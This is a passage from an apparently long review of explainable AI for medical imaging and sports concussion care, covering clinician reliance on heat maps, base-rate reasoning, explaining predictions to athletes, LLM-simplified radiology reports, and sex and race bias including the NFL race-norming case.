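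One of the more reliable studies in the review followed 45 emergency physicians who used a model with Grad-CAM heat maps during real shifts. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer scans, and more detailed explanations made their diagnoses less accurate. The two studies with a safety benefit both tested ways to keep clinicians from automatically accepting the model's output. One added friction to the process, and the other gave clinicians contrasting explanations. This approach is more promising than adding another heat map, but it needs testing on brain scans.

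### When explanations disagree

Two conflicting explanations of the same prediction might confuse a doctor. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care about this. The clinicians looked at a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. In one example, the first explanation method's top factor matched the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did. In the other, both methods identified the right factor but ranked it differently.

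The disagreement did not bother the clinicians much, as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient and form their own view either way. Six of the 14 indicated that an accurate prediction mattered more to them than an accurate explanation. They thought explanations were most useful for complicated patients, for junior staff, and while people were still getting used to a tool.

All the alerts in these examples were correct, so the interviews can't show what would happen if a false alert came with a convincing explanation. The clinicians could also check an alert by measuring the patient's breathing or blood pressure. The team doctor would have no such check on the footballer's score, so if SHAP and another method gave different explanations for it, the doctor would not know which to believe.

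In interviews at a children's hospital in Toronto, researchers showed 16 people, nearly all of them intensive-care staff, a model's prediction about whether a baby could safely come off a ventilator. They then showed them seven displays, two of which contained contradictory information. When an explanation conflicted with what they knew, many participants assumed that their own judgement must be wrong, while others rejected the explanation. A faulty explanation can therefore do harm if it leads a doctor to abandon sound medical knowledge.

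### Does a well-tested model need an explanation?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always used treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it acts, and researchers still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. In both cases, doctors had good evidence that the drugs helped. On this view, hospitals should ask for careful evidence that a model is accurate and useful, and should not insist on an explanation of how it works.

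Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) added that current explanation methods can't do what people expect of them for individual patients. They recommended thorough internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve the goals people usually have for explanations (quoted in Nicolson and colleagues). The experiments with wrong advice support their view. If a doctor can't use a heat map to recognise a model's errors, it is more useful to know how often the model makes them.

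The Toronto team used its interviews to develop an ethical framework for decisions in intensive care, published in 2025. Under the framework, clinicians should weigh the medical evidence, the patient's circumstances and goals, and what is known about the model, then choose the option with the best balance of benefit and risk for the patient. The model does not have to be explainable. Participants most consistently wanted to know how well the model had performed on patients in their own unit. One experienced physician pointed to medicine's long record of "using things that work even if we don't understand them", but a few participants would not accept a black box at all.

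The comparison with drugs assumes that someone has shown a benefit to patients, usually in a randomised trial. But many imaging tools have been tested only for accuracy, often without a doctor using them. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies evaluate algorithms in isolation. In Savage and colleagues' hospital study, a tool with promising results in earlier research did not improve reports. A hospital that accepts London's argument should therefore demand more evidence than it usually gets.

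Validation results from one place may also not apply in another. In an earlier test on scans from India, qER had an AUC of 0.922 for mass effect, in which swelling or a growth pushes brain tissue aside. In Novak and colleagues' Oxford scans, the AUC was 0.604, not much better than chance, although the estimate is imprecise because few patients had mass effect. An overall figure would have hidden this difference. The result supports local testing more than it supports explanations, but it weakens the case for relying on published accuracy alone.

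Rudin's objection is more fundamental. People noticed that the model built from children's emergency notes included a question that gave away the diagnosis, but a validation study with the same flaw in its data would have favoured that model. This strongly supports using readable models and explanations that help developers look for faults, but a busy doctor may not find the same faults from a heat map.

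The case for putting validation first is convincing for a bleeding detector. Experts can usually agree on whether a scan shows blood, so researchers can measure how often the tool is wrong, and the overlay lets a radiologist check each result. Concussion has no similar standard, so developers can't fully validate the footballer's score, and an explanation can't make up for that. Until there is a better way to confirm a concussion, the team doctor should give the score little weight.

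### What the screen should show

A display should help the clinician decide how far to rely on this prediction for this patient. Five items are worth the space:

| Item | Bleeding detector on head CT | Concussion score from an athlete's MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "Suspected bleeding" and the type | The score and the threshold for a positive result |
| Uncertainty | How often such alerts are right at this hospital | How many athletes with similar scores had a concussion |
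| Location | Overlay on the original scan, easy to switch off | None, because there is no agreed visible lesion |
| Known failures | Small bleeds, calcium deposits, streaks, earlier brain surgery | Untested in migraine, neck injury or old concussion |
| Population tested | Adults in emergency departments, with the number and place | Number of concussed and uninjured athletes, sport, sex, scanner and days since injury |

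The prediction should use the same words as the clinician's decision. A head CT tool can report suspected bleeding because the clinician has to look for it. But a concussion score should not appear as "fit to play" or "unfit to play", because the model was not trained to predict that.

An estimate of a prediction's uncertainty is useful only if someone has checked that it is accurate. Six of the 14 critical-care clinicians whom Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed wanted to see how certain a prediction was and how it might be biased. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also lists confidence signals and feedback on performance among the features that helped clinicians match their trust to a tool's ability. But a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. If a hospital has counted how many of its alerts were correct, it can tell clinicians that "about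 30 of every 100 alerts here turn out to be bleeding", which is easier to use than "confidence 94%".

When the tool has detected something visible, it should show the location as an overlay and keep the original scan beside it. If the colours come from a heat map, they should be labelled that way. The tool can keep heat maps and lists of attributions behind a button for people who want them. The critical-care clinicians similarly preferred short, optional explanations with details available on request.

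AI-REACT excluded patients with earlier brain surgery and scans with metal artefacts because qER is known to give inaccurate results in both cases. A display could warn the doctor when either applies to the current patient, instead of leaving the warning in a manual. It could also show that the tool often misses a particular kind of bleed, so that a negative result doesn't reassure the doctor too much.

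The population line shows a doctor whether the model was tested on anyone like the patient. For Ly and colleagues' model, it would read: "Tested on 29 concussed and 48 uninjured university athletes within 72 hours of injury. Detected 64% of concussions." The team doctor can quickly see from this that a low score does not rule out a concussion.

Timing also affects how clinicians use a display. Several radiologists in Del Gaizo's survey complained that results arrived during or after their dictation, when they were too late to help but could still cause legal worries. For decisions that can wait a minute, the software could ask for the doctor's opinion before showing the prediction. The team doctor would record the SCAT6 and examination findings before seeing the score, and the notes would show any later change of mind.

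## Explaining a prediction to an athlete

The first decision after a blow to the head is whether to tell anyone, and often only the athlete can make it. An article from the McGill Office for Science and Society (2026) describes Rowan Stringer, a 17-year-old rugby player in Ontario who hurt her head several times in five days in May 2013. She texted friends about her headaches and admitted that she probably had a concussion, but kept playing. She injured her head again in a match, never regained consciousness, and died four days later. Her death led to an Ontario law on concussion in sport. Researchers still disagree about whether a second blow to a recovering brain causes a distinct fatal syndrome. There is better evidence, reported by Patricios and colleagues, that athletes who play on or see a clinician late take longer to recover.

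A suspected concussion is reason enough to take a player off, so that decision shouldn't depend on a prediction. The footballer is asking about returning to play, which is a slower decision.

Some athletes also have to decide whether to retire. The Australian cricketer Will Pucovski retired in 2025, aged 27, after repeated concussions and lasting headaches, dizziness and fatigue, as an expert medical panel had recommended. Patricios and colleagues found no clear evidence that any single factor would settle such a decision. They want clinicians to discuss the evidence and its gaps, the benefits of sport and how much risk the athlete is willing to accept.

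### Returning to sport

The Amsterdam panel's return-to-sport strategy has six steps. The panel intends to review its statement before the end of 2027, so the details may change.

| Step | What the athlete does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Daily activities, such as walking |
| 2 | Light, then moderate, aerobic exercise, such as stationary cycling |
| 3 | Running and individual drills away from the team, with no risk of a head impact |
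| 4 | Harder training drills without contact, which can be with the team |
| 5 | Full-contact practice |
| 6 | Normal match play |

Step 1 can begin within 24 hours of the injury, and each step usually takes at least a day. During the first three steps, symptoms may rise by up to two points on a ten-point scale for less than an hour. If they get worse than that, the athlete stops and tries again the next day. The athlete can start step 4 only when they have no symptoms, even after hard exercise, and the clinician finds no remaining problems with thinking or on examination. An athlete whose symptoms come back after that returns to step 3. A health professional should confirm in writing that the athlete is ready for unrestricted play.

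The whole process takes at least a week. Across 57 studies, athletes took an average of 19.8 days to return to sport without restrictions. Students should be fully back at their studies before they fully return to sport, and 93% of athletes manage this within ten days.

These steps answer most of the footballer's question without a scan. Walking and gentle cycling are fine two days after the collision, and strict rest until the symptoms clear doesn't help. Contact training next week is possible only if the headaches go away soon or the doctor finds another cause for them.

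A scan-based prediction might eventually help estimate how long recovery will take, although early symptoms are still the best predictor of that. It might also detect changes that outlast the symptoms. *Return to Play Following Concussion*, a review of brain imaging, describes studies that used a type of MRI to measure chemicals in athletes' brains. The balance between two of these chemicals changed after a concussion and showed signs of recovery within 30 days. According to both the review and the Amsterdam panel, such methods are not ready for clinical care.

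A concussion score doesn't predict whether an athlete can safely play. To train a model that does, researchers would have to follow athletes after they return to their sport and record who is harmed. The study would have to be very large, because serious harm is rare.

### What a positive result means

As with the EEG classifier, what a positive result means depends on who is tested. Suppose a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A clinic uses it on 200 athletes with a suspected concussion, half of whom have one. A league uses the same test to screen 1,000 players, 20 of whom have a concussion.

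| | Clinic | League |
|---|---|---|
| Concussed, positive | 80 | 16 |
| Not concussed, positive | 20 | 196 |
| Concussed, negative | 20 | 4 |
| Not concussed, negative | 80 | 784 |

In the clinic, 80 of the 100 athletes with a positive result have a concussion. In the league, 16 of 212 do, or about one in 13. An athlete who hears only that "the test is 80% accurate" can't tell these situations apart.

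A negative result is also less reliable in the clinic than in the league. In the league, four of the 788 players with a negative result are concussed, about one in 200. In the clinic, 20 of the 100 with a negative result are concussed, so an athlete with symptoms and a negative result still has a one-in-five chance of a concussion.

A doctor can do the same calculation for one athlete by using odds:

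odds after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

For this test, the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the clinic, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. In the league, they rise from 20:980 to 80:980, a probability of about 7.5%.

Real sideline tests have the same problem. In the King-Devick Test, athletes read numbers aloud as fast as they can, and a clinician compares their time with their preseason result. *Reliability, Measurement Error, and Exploratory Diagnostic Discrimination of the King-Devick Test* (Hecimovich, 2026) examined the test in women's roller derby and rugby league, using 388 preseason assessments and 52 diagnosed concussions. When a slowdown of at least 0.93 seconds counted as positive, the test had a sensitivity of 92.3% and a specificity of 82.1%. If 20 of 1,000 screened players were concussed, about 18 of 194 positive results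 would be correct.

Even those rates may overstate the test's accuracy, because Hecimovich chose the cut-off from the same data and the comparison group was healthy players who repeated the test on the same day, not players with a suspected concussion who turned out to be uninjured. The cut-off is also much smaller than the test's measurement error of about four seconds. Hecimovich advises against using the test by itself.

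### Two explanations of the same result

Now suppose the footballer's positive result came from Ly and colleagues' model, whose sensitivity of 64% and accuracy of 74% imply a specificity of about 80%. The doctor could explain the result badly:

> "The AI is 74% accurate, and it's picked up a concussion. The red area on this picture is where your brain has been damaged. You can play again once the scan is clear."

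The model classified 74% of all athletes in one study correctly, which doesn't mean that this footballer has a 74% chance of having a concussion. The tissue in the red area may be healthy. The test of recovery promised in the last sentence doesn't exist.

After an inconclusive examination, the doctor might put the chance of a concussion at 50%. Of 100 athletes in that position, the model would detect 32 of the 50 with a concussion and wrongly mark ten of the other 50. A better explanation would use those counts:

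> "A research program looked at your memory test and at how water moves through your brain. It rated you as more like the concussed athletes it had learned from than the uninjured ones. That makes a concussion more likely, but not certain. If I were this unsure about 100 athletes, about 42 would get your result, and about 32 of those 42 would have a concussion. Those numbers are rough because they come from a study of 77 people, and we don't know how well the program works when headaches have other causes. It can't show where you're hurt or when you can play. You've had headaches since a collision, so I'm treating this as a concussion. You can't do contact training until the headaches have gone, and you need to tell someone straight away if they get worse."

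This explanation gives a reason, a rough probability and a plan. The figure of 32 out of 42 is probably too high, because the doctor's examination already included a memory test and the model counts similar evidence again.

A negative result would hardly change the plan. Of the 58 athletes who got one, 18 would still have a concussion, a chance of nearly one in three, and no doctor should send a footballer with headaches into contact training at that risk. If neither result would change the plan for next week, the doctor should tell the footballer so before the scan.

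### Pictures of the brain

An explanation for an athlete is better without the heat map. Many researchers have worried that brain pictures make people believe weak claims. This worry comes largely from three experiments on US students that McCabe and Castel (2008) describe in *Seeing is believing*.

In the first experiment, 156 students read made-up news stories with faulty reasoning. One story claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because both activities use the temporal lobe. Students rated the reasoning higher when a story came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph or no picture. The second experiment compared a brain image with a less recognisable map of brain activity, and the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test (p = 0.07). In the third, 108 students read a real BBC article about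 using brain scans to detect criminals. Those who saw a brain image agreed more strongly that scans could work as a lie detector, by 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

The result didn't replicate well. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten experiments based on the third original experiment, with 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by only 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14).

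Words had a clearer effect than pictures. In five more experiments, Michael and colleagues tested whether neuroscience language makes bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying. Combined with an earlier study, the results showed that it raised satisfaction ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. A team doctor should therefore be at least as careful with a phrase like "abnormal diffusivity in the corpus callosum" as with a picture.

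However, the people in these experiments saw a generic brain beside a news story. A footballer could mistake a heat map of their own brain for a picture of the injury, and the failed replications don't show otherwise. The doctor has good reason to leave the map out unless the footballer asks for it. Anyone who sees it needs to know that the colours don't mark an injury.

### Scan reports rewritten by language models

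Athletes may read their scan report before a doctor explains it. US law requires immediate release of medical records to patients, and patients in the UK can read reports on the NHS app. A language model can rewrite these reports in plain English in seconds.

Patients find radiology reports easier to understand when a large language model has simplified them. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies with 12,922 rewritten reports. On scales that typically run from 1 to 5, patients rated how understandable the reports were, giving the rewritten ones an average of 4.0 and the originals 2.2. In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), 200 cancer patients received either a standard CT report or a simplified one. The typical reading time was seven minutes for the standard report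 and two for the simplified one, and patients who read the simplified version reported much better comprehension.

Quiz results can be less impressive. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* (2026) describes an experiment in which 803 online volunteers read either an original brain MRI report or a version simplified by ChatGPT. Those who read the original answered an average of 5.61 out of seven questions correctly, compared with 5.78 for those who read the simplified version. Most volunteers had a university degree and did well even with the original, so there was little room to improve.

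Summaries may help people more if they find medical English hard. *AI summaries clarify lung screening results* reports a survey of 1,815 US adults in which summaries of screening results helped most among those who rated their own English and health literacy as low. An earlier review, cited in the brain MRI experiment, found that plain language, glossaries and illustrations all help patients understand reports.

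The evidence is mixed on whether simplified reports reduce anxiety. The simplified brain MRI report made no difference to volunteers' anxiety, and those who understood the report better were slightly more anxious. But the volunteers were reading about a stranger, so the experiment is weak evidence of how an injured athlete would feel. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability*, a study with 800 patients, found that simplified reports improved comprehension and reduced anxiety, though they sometimes left out anatomical details.

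Alabed and colleagues put the overall error rate for rewritten reports at 7.2% and the rate of clinically significant errors at 0.9%, but the second figure comes from only two studies. In the trial with cancer patients, radiologists found severe factual errors in 4% of the simplified reports and severe omissions in 4%. A clinician therefore needs to check every rewritten report before an athlete acts on it.

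### Does the story match the model?

A rewritten radiology report is easier to check than an explanation of a model's prediction, because the rewrite can be compared with the original. To explain a prediction, a language model usually turns a list of SHAP values into a story. *NEURON* (2026) describes a clinical system that does this. Its stories scored 0.79 for helping people make sense of a prediction, compared with 0.27 for the raw SHAP values. The stories mentioned factors that made up about 94% of the total attribution, but a story can mention a factor and still get its effect backwards.

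*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) proposes an automatic check that a written explanation matches the SHAP table it describes. A language model reads the finished explanation and extracts each input's rank and value, and whether the input raised or lowered the prediction. Software then compares these with the table and lists any mismatches.

In the earlier example with two inputs, the symptom score contributed 0.30 to the footballer's risk and the diffusion measure 0.20. Suppose the story reads, "The main reason was unusual water movement in your brain, caused by torn nerve fibres." The check would catch the wrong ranking. Because the SHAP table contains nothing about causes, the check would probably miss the invented claim about torn nerve fibres, which is the part the footballer is most likely to remember.

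Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found a similar problem outside medicine. They asked five language models to explain decisions about credit, jobs and education from SHAP values. Certain values in a person's data led the models to make plausible but false statements.

Even a story that matches the SHAP table perfectly repeats any error in the prediction or the SHAP values. A story based on a heat map is harder to check, because a heat map has no named inputs to compare it with. For a concussion score, a few fixed sentences written by a clinician, with blanks for the numbers, would be safer than a new story for each athlete.

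### "Your brain looks five years older"

Athletes considering retirement may hear long-term damage described as a brain age. Guay and colleagues found a five-year difference in brain age between former athletes with and without persistent symptoms, but the estimate was very uncertain, and the true difference could be close to zero.

Suppose a former player's brain age gap is five years. This result gives little information about that player, although "Your brain looks five years older" sounds like a measurement of damage. If the gaps in each group follow a bell curve with the study's averages and spread, about 39 of every 100 athletes with persistent symptoms would have a gap of at least five years, as would about 20 of every 100 without them.

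A fairer wording would be: "The program's estimate of your age was five years too high. It's often off by that much, and we don't know whether the difference means anything for your health." Because the result is so uncertain, a doctor might reasonably decide not to mention it.

### Brain tissue and living athletes

News about brain research can be just as hard for an athlete to interpret. *Repeated head trauma causes neuron loss and inflammation in young athletes* (2025) describes how Boston University researchers examined brain tissue from people who had died before the age of 51, many of them after years of contact sport. Several types of brain cell had changed before the first signs of chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE), a degenerative disease linked to repeated head impacts. The changes were greater in people with more years of such impacts. One of the researchers, quoted by Jones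 in *Effects of repeated head trauma in young athletes*, concludes that "even athletes without CTE can have substantial brain injury".

This is important evidence about what head impacts may do, but doctors can't use it to test the footballer. The researchers analysed individual cells in tissue taken after death, and doctors still can't diagnose CTE in a living person. A scan-based test would first have to detect the same changes from outside the skull. Researchers would then need to measure how often it was right in living athletes, including those who never develop the disease. Jones describes detection during life as work still to be done.

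A tissue study also can't establish the footballer's personal risk. Patricios and colleagues point out that brain-bank studies of former athletes can't quantify risk, and the brains families donate may not be typical. According to the McGill article, a 2026 study found that at least a quarter of the former NFL players who died between 2016 and 2021 had CTE, but this can't show how many current players will develop it.

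Studies that follow groups of athletes over time are more useful to a university footballer who asks about dementia. In the studies Patricios and colleagues reviewed, former male amateur athletes had no higher risk of cognitive impairment or neurodegenerative disease than other men, but former professional American football and soccer players died of neurological diseases more often than the general population. Most of these studies couldn't account for genes, smoking, education or other influences on brain health. The answer is less certain for women because, as Edelstein and colleagues note, concussion researchers have mostly studied men.

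### Who else sees the prediction

A coach who wants the footballer back may welcome a low concussion score. Concussion Alliance's *Possible future use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to support sports-related concussion care* (2026) summarises Danny Walmsley and Damian Bailey's more hopeful argument that an independent model could give medical staff objective evidence and so reduce the pressure from athletes, coaches and teams to return too soon. They also warn that a model could wrongly rate an injury as low-risk, and that it isn't clear who controls athletes' medical data.

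The hopeful argument works only when the score is high. A coach can quote a low score against the doctor, even though one in five athletes with a negative result in the clinic example had a concussion. A conflict of interest can also arise if the club or league pays for the model, chooses its threshold or owns the data.

In their advice on retirement, Patricios and colleagues say that clinicians should explain their role in an athlete's care to the athlete and declare any actual or potential conflict of interest. They say the same principles apply to coaches and managers. A team doctor paid by the club should therefore say so before discussing a prediction.

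The rules for overruling a prediction should favour caution. A clinician should be able to keep an athlete out despite a low score, and to reject a high score when the examination clearly points to something else. Coaches should not be able to overrule the clinician in either direction. The athlete can always choose not to play, but can't use a low score to demand clearance.

The footballer had the scan as a research volunteer, so agreeing to the scan didn't automatically mean agreeing to share the result with the team. Before the scan, a consent form should cover:

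- whether the footballer will receive the prediction, and who will explain it
- who else will see it, including coaches, the university, insurers and future clubs
- whether anyone may use it in decisions about playing, selection or contracts
- how long the researchers will keep the scan, and whether a company may train other models on it
- what happens if the scan shows something unexpected, such as a tumour
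- how to refuse or withdraw without losing medical care or a place in the team

A footballer's signature is weak evidence of willing consent if they expect to lose their place on the team by refusing. Someone outside the team should ask for consent, and the coach shouldn't know who refused.

Some athletes described their experiences at the Amsterdam conference, but none sat on the expert panel or had direct input into its statement. The experiments on brain pictures and rewritten reports tested students, online volunteers and patients, so their results may not apply to an injured athlete who badly wants to play. A better study would give athletes with suspected concussions different explanations of the same kind of result. A week later, researchers could check what the athletes remembered, whether they had reported all their symptoms and whether they had stayed out of contact training.

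## Checking predictions and explanations across sex and race

Most of the evidence behind a female footballer's concussion care comes from men. *Under-representation of female athletes in research* (2022) examined 171 human studies cited by three influential concussion guidelines. The samples were 80.1% male, and 40.4% of the studies included no women. In a BJSM blog post, *Under-representation of women in research informing concussion consensus and position statements*, lead author Christopher D'Lauro reports that 69 studies had only male participants and two had only female participants.

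Edelstein and colleagues report the same percentages but mistakenly put the number of studies at 161. The three guidelines cited 93, 13 and 65 studies, a total of 171. 69 is 40.4% of 171 but 42.9% of 161. The guidelines date from 2014, 2017 and 2019, so the count doesn't cover the research behind the Amsterdam statement.

According to *Are Sex Differences in Collegiate and High School Sports-Related Concussion Reflected in the Guidelines?*, women make up 43.7% of US college athletes. D'Lauro attributes part of men's overrepresentation in concussion research to sports such as American football, whose large squads and frequent concussions make data easy to collect. Tjønndal and Røsten reviewed 24 machine-learning studies and also found mostly male teenagers and adults from North American team sports, although 34 of the 61 student athletes in one EEG study were women.

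The imbalance matters more because concussion affects people differently. *Concussion in Female Athletes of Contact Sports*, a 2024 review, found that women have a higher rate of concussion than men, and more numerous and severe symptoms afterwards. There is too little evidence on race to draw a conclusion. *Race, ethnicity, and clinical outcome following sport-related concussion* compared 48 African American and 48 white athletes and found that the African American athletes had larger declines in processing speed a week after injury. A study of 45 college athletes found no link between race and cognitive performance.

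### How an average hides a gap

Suppose researchers test a concussion model on 100 athletes, 80 of them men:

| | Tested | Classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| Women | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Everyone | 100 | 81 | 81% |

A women's team that chose the model for its 81% accuracy would get 65%.

Reporting the two groups separately may not be enough either. With 20 women and 80 men, the margin of error on accuracy is about 21 percentage points for women and 8 for men. The margin on the 20-point gap between them is about 22 points, so the 95% interval runs from −2 to 42. The researchers could correctly report "no significant difference between the sexes" even though the model's error rate was more than twice as high in women. To shrink the margin on the gap to 10 points, they would need about 500 athletes with the same mix of men and women, or about 270 if half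 were women.

Accuracy can also be the wrong measure for comparing groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used software to search for groups in which a model performs poorly. For one group of men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89% but sensitivity was only 10%, give or take 10 points. Accuracy stayed high because few of these men had the condition (about 7%, calculated from the published rates).

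### Does transparency lead to fairer care?

Edelstein and colleagues argue that explainable models can help to correct the imbalance in concussion research. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Researchers have mostly studied men, so they may have missed how concussion differs in women.
2. Machine learning can find subtle sex-specific patterns in brain scans, even with few women in the data.
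3. If the model is transparent, researchers and clinicians can understand those patterns.
4. They can then make better decisions about diagnosis, treatment and prevention for each sex.
5. Transparent findings are also more credible and easier to explain to athletes and their families.
6. Care therefore becomes more effective, better tailored and fairer.

The under-representation of women is well documented, but the evidence for sex-specific patterns is weaker. In the most relevant study in the review, Churchill and colleagues found no difference between male and female athletes in early symptoms or recovery time, but significant sex differences in every imaging measure during recovery. If that result holds up, a model trained on men could easily misread a woman's scan. But Edelstein and colleagues say that existing studies have produced conflicting findings about how men's and women's brains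 differ in structure.

Some of the review's other examples don't support the claim. A network that tells male from female brains with 90% accuracy detects sex differences, not the effects of concussion. To find a sex-specific sign of injury, researchers need to compare concussed and uninjured athletes of both sexes and show that the injury changes the brain differently in women. The New York University study of contact and non-contact athletes, which the review also cites, included only men, none of whom had a known concussion.

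The claim about small samples is the weakest part of the argument. Edelstein and colleagues write that machine learning can "obtain sufficient results" with few women, because a small set of good data can be better than a large set of poor data. That may be true, but being better than poor data doesn't make a small sample large enough. A study of 30 concussed athletes might include six women. If the model detects four of the six, its true sensitivity in women could be anywhere from 22% to 96%, and using a different algorithm would not narrow that range.

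They also suggest filling in missing data statistically. If a woman in the study skipped a test, software can estimate her result from her other results and those of similar people. This can't replace data from women who were never recruited.

The paper asserts that transparency leads to fairer care but doesn't show it. It is a narrative review with no new data, and it cites no study in which athletes received fairer care because a model was explainable. An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because explanations didn't help clinicians notice a biased model's errors. Transparency could still help if someone used it to look for unequal treatment. But in the best-known case in sports concussion, unequal treatment went unnoticed for years even though the calculation was simple enough to do by hand.

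### Race-based scoring in the NFL settlement

In 2015 a court approved a settlement between the National Football League (NFL) and nearly 20,000 retired players over brain injuries. Players could claim money for dementia if they scored low enough on cognitive tests. The scoring did not involve brain imaging or machine learning.

A raw score means little until a psychologist compares it with the scores of similar people:

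z = (person's score − average for the comparison group) / standard deviation of that group

In a made-up example, a retired player scores 33 on a test where the standard deviation is 10 and a z-score below −1.5 counts as impaired. If the comparison group averages 50, his z-score is −1.7 and he counts as impaired. If it averages 44, his z-score is −1.1 and he doesn't, because the cutoff drops from 35 to 29.

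The NFL concussion settlement's scoring used one comparison group for Black players and another for everyone else. WHYY's *Judge approves fix to end ‘race-norming’ in NFL concussion deal* explains that neurologists developed the system in the 1990s as a crude way to allow for a patient's socioeconomic background. Such an adjustment might prevent a clinician from wrongly diagnosing dementia in someone who had poor schooling, but in the settlement it meant that a Black player had to be more impaired than a white player to receive the same money. Experts told reporters that the system was not designed for deciding payouts.

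Two former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, exposed the practice by suing the NFL in 2020. Judge Anita Brody dismissed the lawsuit in March 2021 but ordered the league and the players' lawyers to address the problem. That June, the NFL pledged to stop using the adjustment (Axios, *NFL pledges to halt "race-norming" practice, review past brain injury cases*, 2021). Brody approved new race-neutral rules in March 2022.

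WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) reports the first results for 646 Black players whose tests were rescored. Of these, 61 now counted as having early to moderate dementia, with awards averaging more than $600,000. Nearly 250 more had milder dementia and qualified for up to $35,000 in testing and treatment. The adjustment had therefore denied benefits to almost half of the group. The proportion is probably lower among the thousands of other Black retirees, because this group had already passed the programme's other checks.

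The dispute has since spread to the league's disability benefits. In May 2026, the NFL's benefit plans proposed to rescore tests that non-white players had taken since 2012 and to stop adjusting for race, according to Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026). The plans deny wrongdoing.

Comparing decisions for Black and white players with the same raw scores would have exposed the adjustment quickly. A concussion model that combines scans with cognitive tests likewise inherits any race adjustment a psychologist has already made to a memory score. A SHAP chart would list "memory score" as an input without showing how the psychologist calculated it.

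### What image models can tell about a patient

Developers can't solve the problem just by leaving race and sex out of the data. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that deep networks can recognise patients' race from several types of medical image. In *Deep learning identifies morphological determinants of sex differences in the pre-adolescent brain*, a network told boys from girls on brain MRI with 89.6% accuracy. Boys have larger heads on average, so the researchers repeated the test on 2,464 boys and 2,464 girls matched on head size. Accuracy fell only to 87.3%. Correcting for head size therefore leaves most of the information about sex in the scan.

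Models can learn information about race and sex without being trained to predict either. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* retrained only the last part of disease-detection networks to predict age, race or sex, leaving their internal features unchanged. The features contained a lot of information about all three, in chest X-rays and in images of eyes and skin. The researchers link this to unequal performance between groups. But a network may contain information that it doesn't use for its diagnosis, so successfully predicting race from its features is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the network is biased.

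*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared patients within the same hospital, which removes many differences in scanners and diagnostic habits. In chest X-ray models, AUC did not differ significantly between race groups, but the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged did. Training on racially balanced data did not change this.

A small invented example shows how that can happen. Scores of 0.5 or more count as positive:

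| | Scores of concussed athletes | Scores of uninjured athletes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0 of 2 |
| Women | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.5 | 2 of 2 |

Within each sex, every concussed athlete scores higher than every uninjured one, so the AUC is 1.0 for both. But the women's scores are all 0.2 higher than the men's, and both uninjured women are wrongly flagged as concussed. No single threshold classifies all eight athletes correctly. A study that reported only the AUC for each sex would miss this problem.

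### Results from brain imaging

Recent tests of brain-imaging models have found performance gaps between groups of patients in some cases but not others. *A4-MR* (2026) compared several large pretrained networks by training small classifiers on their outputs. On scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large US research collection, one network was 8.3 points better in men than in women at detecting mild cognitive impairment. Another differed by 10.5 points between age groups at detecting Alzheimer's disease. The paper concludes that every model needs calibration for age and scanning protocol before hospitals use it on brain MRI.

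*A4-MR* also tested classifiers trained on only one sex. For estimating brain age, every model did worse when trained on the other sex. But one network, used as a classifier, did 9.2 points worse on women when trained only on women than when trained only on men. A separate model for female athletes might therefore be no better than a shared one, and developers would have to compare the two.

*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) has more reassuring results. The researchers tested a model on conditions including brain cancer, swelling and dementia, and found that it performed broadly similarly across age, sex and race. They measured gaps as the difference between the best and worst AUC among groups. The main gaps were between makes of scanner on two types of MRI, probably because most of the training scans came from Siemens machines. The researchers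 attribute these gaps to natural variation in the data "rather than systematic model failure". Whatever their cause, the gaps still matter for patients whose hospitals use a different make of scanner, and they can lead to racial gaps if hospitals that serve different communities own different machines.

Bias can also enter before the model makes a prediction, when separate software outlines brain regions on the scan to measure their volumes. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) examines whether real differences in volume by sex and race still appear when biased software draws the outlines. If they don't, a SHAP chart will accurately show how the model used the measured volumes, even though those volumes are wrong.

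None of these tests involved concussed athletes. They show that brain MRI models can have gaps between groups, and that the size of a gap depends on the model, the task and the scanner. Developers of a concussion model therefore can't assume that a reassuring result from a dementia model applies to theirs.

### Explanations that fit some groups better

An explanation can be faithful for most people but wrong for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), using explanation methods that imitate a black-box model. They measured fidelity, which is how closely the imitation matched the model's predictions, separately for each group. Their four datasets were tables rather than images, and covered incomes, law students' bar exam results, reoffending, and deaths among 21,139 intensive-care patients.

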